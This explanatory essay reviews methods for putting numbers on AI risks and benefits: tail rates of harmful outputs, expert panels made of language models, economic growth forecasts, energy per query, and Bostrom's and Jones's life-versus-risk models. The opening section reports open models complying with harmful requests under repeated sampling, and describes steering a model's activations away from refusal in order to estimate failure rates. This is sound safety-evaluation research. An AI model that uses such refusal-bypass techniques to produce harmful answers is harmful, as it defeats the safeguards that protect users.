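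In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful output. They say it would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. The expected number is one a day, but some days would have several and others none. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

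Ordinary safety tests are far too small to detect very low failure rates. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At a billion uses a day, a 0.3% rate means three million failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure.

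A harmful output isn't the same as harm, however, and most uses give a model no opportunity to do anything dangerous. With invented numbers, suppose that one use in 10,000 is a dangerous request, the model complies with one in 1,000 of those, and one in 10,000 of the harmful answers leads to a serious injury. Then

10^9 × 10^-4 × 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-2

serious injuries a day, or about four a year. Someone who multiplied the rate of compliance by all billion uses would get a million harmful answers a day instead of 100. The relevant exposure is the number of dangerous requests, and it can change quickly if the public learns that a model answers them.

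### Measuring failures that testers rarely see

Angell and colleagues began by sending each of 313 harmful requests to five open models many times and checking the answers with an automated judge. A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so it can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply.

| Model | Harmful requests it answered when always choosing the likeliest next word | Harmful requests it answered at least once in 10,000 random attempts |
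|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after a single attempt, but not after repeated attempts. The exact figures in the last column depend on the judge. If the judge misclassified one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model would show at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts.

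Since 10,000 attempts per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rates with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They created an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations away from refusal, collected answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was to give them:

estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

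Here x is an answer from the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability that the normal model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does.

Suppose the normal model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one half the time. In 500 attempts with the normal model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all. In 500 attempts with the unsafe version, about 250 answers will be harmful. Each counts for about 1/5,000 on average, so the estimate is

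250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

The unsafe version has to resemble the normal model. If it never produces a kind of harmful answer that the normal model sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't reveal the problem. The researchers reduced this risk by mixing the two, or by letting the unsafe version start an answer and the normal model finish it.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm estimates of 1 in 10,000 or lower. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would contain no failures 37% of the time. The method also requires access to the model's activations and the probability of each answer, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only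 reach through a chat window.

Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate when millions of people ask in their own words. Angell and colleagues found that they could use failure rates across a set of test requests to predict both the average and the worst rate among new requests, but this works only if the new requests resemble the test requests.

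### Language models as panels of risk estimators

Other quantities in a risk estimate, such as the chance that a criminal group with AI assistance breaks into a hospital's network, can't be sampled, so organisations often ask panels of experts to estimate them using the Delphi method. The experts give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts with copies of a language model, each told to act as a different kind of specialist, and had another copy write the summaries.

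The researchers tested accuracy on three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. The panel received all the published success rates except one and estimated the missing figure. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero, so the estimates depended on the models' prior information about the agents and not just on patterns in the numbers.

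These tests used a single round of estimates, so they don't show whether discussion between rounds helps. The success rates are also mostly ordinary percentages. An average error of five points is small when the true figure is 50%, but if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 5% is 50 times too high. High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the models can estimate the chance of rare disasters. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

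Lorenz and Fritz also reran three expert studies with language models in place of the human experts. In one, from 2025, cybersecurity experts had judged how likely someone was to develop working malware with help from language models of different abilities, given a 25% chance without help. Another 2025 study was about a ransomware attack, and the third was about melting ice sheets and sea level. The models' estimates agreed with those of the human panels on most quantities. They differed most on long-range projections and on counts with no upper limit, where the human experts were also least certain. Estimates of these quantities are the most likely to be wrong by orders of magnitude.

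In the ransomware study, one persistent gap between the two language-model panels' estimates came from an ambiguous question. After the researchers reworded it, the panels gave consistent answers. The researchers looked for an ambiguity because the estimates disagreed, so the later agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement at the first attempt would have been. Still, the correction shows an advantage of the method, since a human panel would rarely reconvene to answer one reworded question. Researchers can also rerun the whole study with a language-model panel under a different assumption, to see which inputs change the result by a factor of ten and which hardly matter.

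### Twice as many software flaws

Recorded incidents can help check an estimate, but a count and a rate may give different impressions. Suppose researchers record 50,000 software flaws one year and 100,000 the next because AI tools help them find more, and attackers exploit 1.4% of each year's flaws. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400, while the rate stays the same.

The number of exploited flaws can grow even when the share exploited stays the same. If 1.4% of flaws are exploited each year and the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

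Doubling the number of known flaws need not double the damage. The extra flaws may have existed for years before AI tools found them, and finding a flaw makes software safer if its maintainers fix it before anyone attacks. The share of the second year's flaws that have been exploited could also rise later, because attackers may not yet have tried the newest ones. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many machines run each vulnerable program and the typical loss from an attack, both of which can differ by several orders of magnitude between flaws.

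## Estimating the benefits and resource costs of AI

Forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy differ by more than three orders of magnitude, although most of them predict that AI will speed up growth. They also come in different units, such as a percentage over ten years, percentage points a year or trillions of dollars, so readers have to convert them before comparing them.

### What a growth rate adds up to

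If AI makes output grow by an extra g each year, then after t years output is larger by

(1 + g)^t − 1

| Extra growth a year | Larger after 10 years by | Larger after 25 years by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 28% |
| 30% | 1,279% | about 70,500% |

Multiplying an extra annual growth rate by ten gives nearly the right total for ten years when the rate is 0.1% or 1%. At 30%, it gives 300%, less than a quarter of the true figure, because growth compounds.

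### From 0.66% to explosive growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the increase in GDP as 1.1–1.6%, which is higher because businesses would also invest more.

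The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. Acemoglu starts with 19.9% of tasks, assumes that businesses will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, and takes an average labour saving of about 27% from experiments with early language models. Labour makes up roughly 57% of costs, so the gain is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

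*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of the same formula and arrives at about 20%. It assumes that automating all the exposed tasks will be profitable, which makes the estimate 4.3 times larger, and projects a productivity gain of 175.1% on each task as models improve, which makes it another 6.5 times larger:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 20%

The second step is doubtful. Workers who produce 175% more per hour cut the labour cost of a task by 64%, which would give about 7% in the formula. But Acemoglu's 27% is probably too low for the rest of the decade, because models have become far more capable since those experiments.

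Other estimates lie in between. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews many more, including projections from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD. Models of explosive growth give the highest estimates. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) cites Tom Davidson's tentative 30% probability that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100.

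| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (productivity) | 0.07% | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.7% | 7% |
| OECD (labour productivity in the most exposed countries) | 0.4–1.3% | 4–14% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 1.8% | 20% |
| Growth of 30% a year instead of 3% | 26% | about 930% |

The jump to the last row comes from a feedback loop that is missing or weak in the other forecasts. If AI can do both research and ordinary work, its discoveries raise output. The extra output funds more AI, which can multiply faster than human researchers and makes more discoveries.

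The main objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate and so limit total output. If AI does 90% of a project instantly but people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, the project takes a tenth of the time, so output can rise at most tenfold. If people still do half the work, output can only double. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent growth models in which such "weak links" slow growth even though AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. These bottlenecks limit how far output can rise but not necessarily how fast, and a tenfold rise within a decade would still be explosive growth.

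### What economists expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, only slightly faster than the recent 2.4%.

The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s in this scenario was 3.5% a year, compared with 5.3% among AI experts. Because growth compounds, one extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

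Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing out that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between published forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work, while most economists don't. But experts in the survey disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Both can be true because the published models are based on different assumptions about AI's abilities, while the survey respondents all considered the same abilities.

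A median forecast also barely reflects unlikely but enormous gains. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI adds 5% to output and a 5% chance that it adds 930%. The median gain is 5%, but the average is 51%. The average overstates the gain in wellbeing, since extra income matters less to people who are already rich.

### Energy and water for one query

The world's data centres use about 15 orders of magnitude more energy than one chatbot query, which makes it easy to confuse scales. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, according to CBS News.

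These are tiny amounts for a household. *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (Axios, 2025) compares Google's figure to less than nine seconds of television. *How much electricity does AI consume?* (Hannah Ritchie, 2025) equates ten simple questions with about ten seconds of microwaving. Someone who asks 20 questions a day uses about a teaspoon of water, while a 65-litre shower uses as much as 250,000 questions. Google's water figure excludes what power stations use, but even if the total were ten times as high, the shower would use as much as 25,000 questions.

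*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 estimates of the energy AI tasks use. Estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, mostly because they covered different models and counted different equipment. Google's figure, for example, falls to 0.10 Wh if it includes only the active AI chips. Five estimates for typical large chatbots ranged only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

The type of task makes a far larger difference:

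| Task | Energy | Time a 1,000-watt microwave could run | Average power if a billion people did it once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1.2 seconds | 14 megawatts |
| Image | 1.2 Wh | 4 seconds | 50 megawatts |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 17 seconds | 200 megawatts |
| Short video | 124 Wh | 7 minutes | 5.2 gigawatts |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 9 minutes | 6.3 gigawatts |
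| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 2 hours | 90 gigawatts |

The figures for agents are the least certain, because they come from two people's usage logs and from assumptions about energy use, which no company has disclosed. Estimates for a single task range from 60 to 290 Wh. Energy use also depends on how the hardware is used. In one test setup, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured 63 times as much energy per token for an agent working through steps in sequence as for a fully busy server.

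### Why the total is large

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the world used, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

Simple chat accounts for very little of it. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA imagines ten billion queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, and allows a generous 1 Wh for each:

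10^10 queries × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.65 TWh a year

This is less than 1% of what data centres use. Kauf (2026), in a presentation also called *Key questions on energy and AI*, makes the same point by saying that the data centres' electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read. A rough calculation supports this. At 0.34 Wh per answer, 485 TWh could generate about 650 answers a day for each of six billion adults. If an answer has 300 words, reading them all would take each adult about 13 hours a day.

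A single AI query uses a negligible amount of electricity, and data centres use a large amount in total, but multiplying the first figure by the number of users doesn't give the second, because data centres also run websites, store files, train AI models and generate video. Bahi cites an estimate that servers designed for AI will use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. AI companies haven't disclosed how much of their own share goes to chat, training and agents.

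Someone who correctly dismisses the energy use of chat could badly underestimate that of agents. If a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and delegated ten tasks to agents every day, Bahi calculates that their requests would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all data centres are expected to use in 2026. The IEA says the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But an agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a chat answer, so switching from chat to agents cancels more than two years of such progress.

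The choice of comparison also affects how large the total seems. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which is around 3% of the world's electricity but also slightly more than the IEA says Japan uses today. Data centres already account for 20–30% of electricity demand in some regions where they are concentrated, so a local grid can struggle even though the global share is small.

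### Lives lost and lives saved

To compare AI's risks with its benefits, people need to express both in the same unit. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI prevented a tenth of those deaths for ten years, it would save 60 million lives.

The risk outweighs the benefits in this example, but a modestly lower probability would reverse the result, because the two sides are equal when the risk is 0.73%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was above that level and the superforecasters' was below it, so people who accept different estimates could reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about the benefits.

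Counting deaths also ignores how many years of life each person loses. If extinction would take away 40 years of life per person on average, and preventing a death from disease adds ten years, then the 1% risk is an expected loss of 3.3 billion years of life and the medical benefit is a gain of 0.6 billion. The risk is more than five times as large as the benefit when measured in years of life, compared with 1.4 times when measured in deaths.

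Including future people changes the estimate even more. If 100 billion more people would otherwise be born, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of another billion lives, about 17 times the 60 million saved. This assumes that preventing people from ever existing is a loss.

Few real decisions are between having AI and never having it. If a delay postpones the medical benefit, each year of delay means six million more deaths, or 0.07% of the people alive. Judged by lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.92%.

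### A 97% risk and its critics

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares risk and benefit in years of life for people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than people could stop ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that such an AI kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

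(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These are break-even points for average life expectancy, not risks that Bostrom recommends taking. At 97%, nearly every possible outcome is that everyone dies.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is usually a few years at most, but is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. The best delay also differs between people, since those who are old or ill have more to lose by waiting.

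The basic model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which exaggerates the cost of a short delay. It implies 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day adds up to. The threshold for waiting changes accordingly:

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | A year's delay must lower AI risk by more than |
|---|---|---|
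| Deaths, if AI would prevent a tenth of them | 6 million lives | 0.07 points |
| Deaths, if AI would prevent nearly all of them | 62 million lives | 0.76 points |
| The same, at the model's death rate | 205 million lives | 2.5 points |
| Only humanity's survival, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | a 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.1 points |

The thresholds are approximate and apply when the AI risk is small. The last row follows the approach of *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which weighs AI risk against other threats to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

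Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object more to what Bostrom leaves out than to the arithmetic. One LessWrong commenter expected people to promote faster AI development using a technically correct calculation that assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. In an introduction to the paper, he also acknowledged that the analysis omits future generations and other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

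The critics are right that the 97% figure can't settle policy. It depends on the assumptions that everyone's life expectancy would increase 35-fold and that the only choice is between launching now and never launching. The calculation does show that lives would be lost during a delay, which anyone who counts only the risk of launching will miss.

### Exchanging money for survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction then equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

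Suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, and let c be consumption as a multiple of its starting level. If the value of consumption grows with its logarithm, this ratio is 6 + ln c. It reaches ten after about 40 years, when consumption is 55 times its starting level and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, the ratio is 7c − 1. It then reaches ten in less than five years, when consumption has risen by only 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

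The same growth forecast can therefore justify very different risks, depending on how much people value becoming richer. Health gains can justify more risk, because longer lives don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* finds that an AI that raised growth to 10% and doubled lifespans could justify a risk of about 30%, and that raising growth from 10% to infinity would barely change the result. In these versions of the model, whether AI can prevent deaths matters much more than whether growth is fast or explosive.
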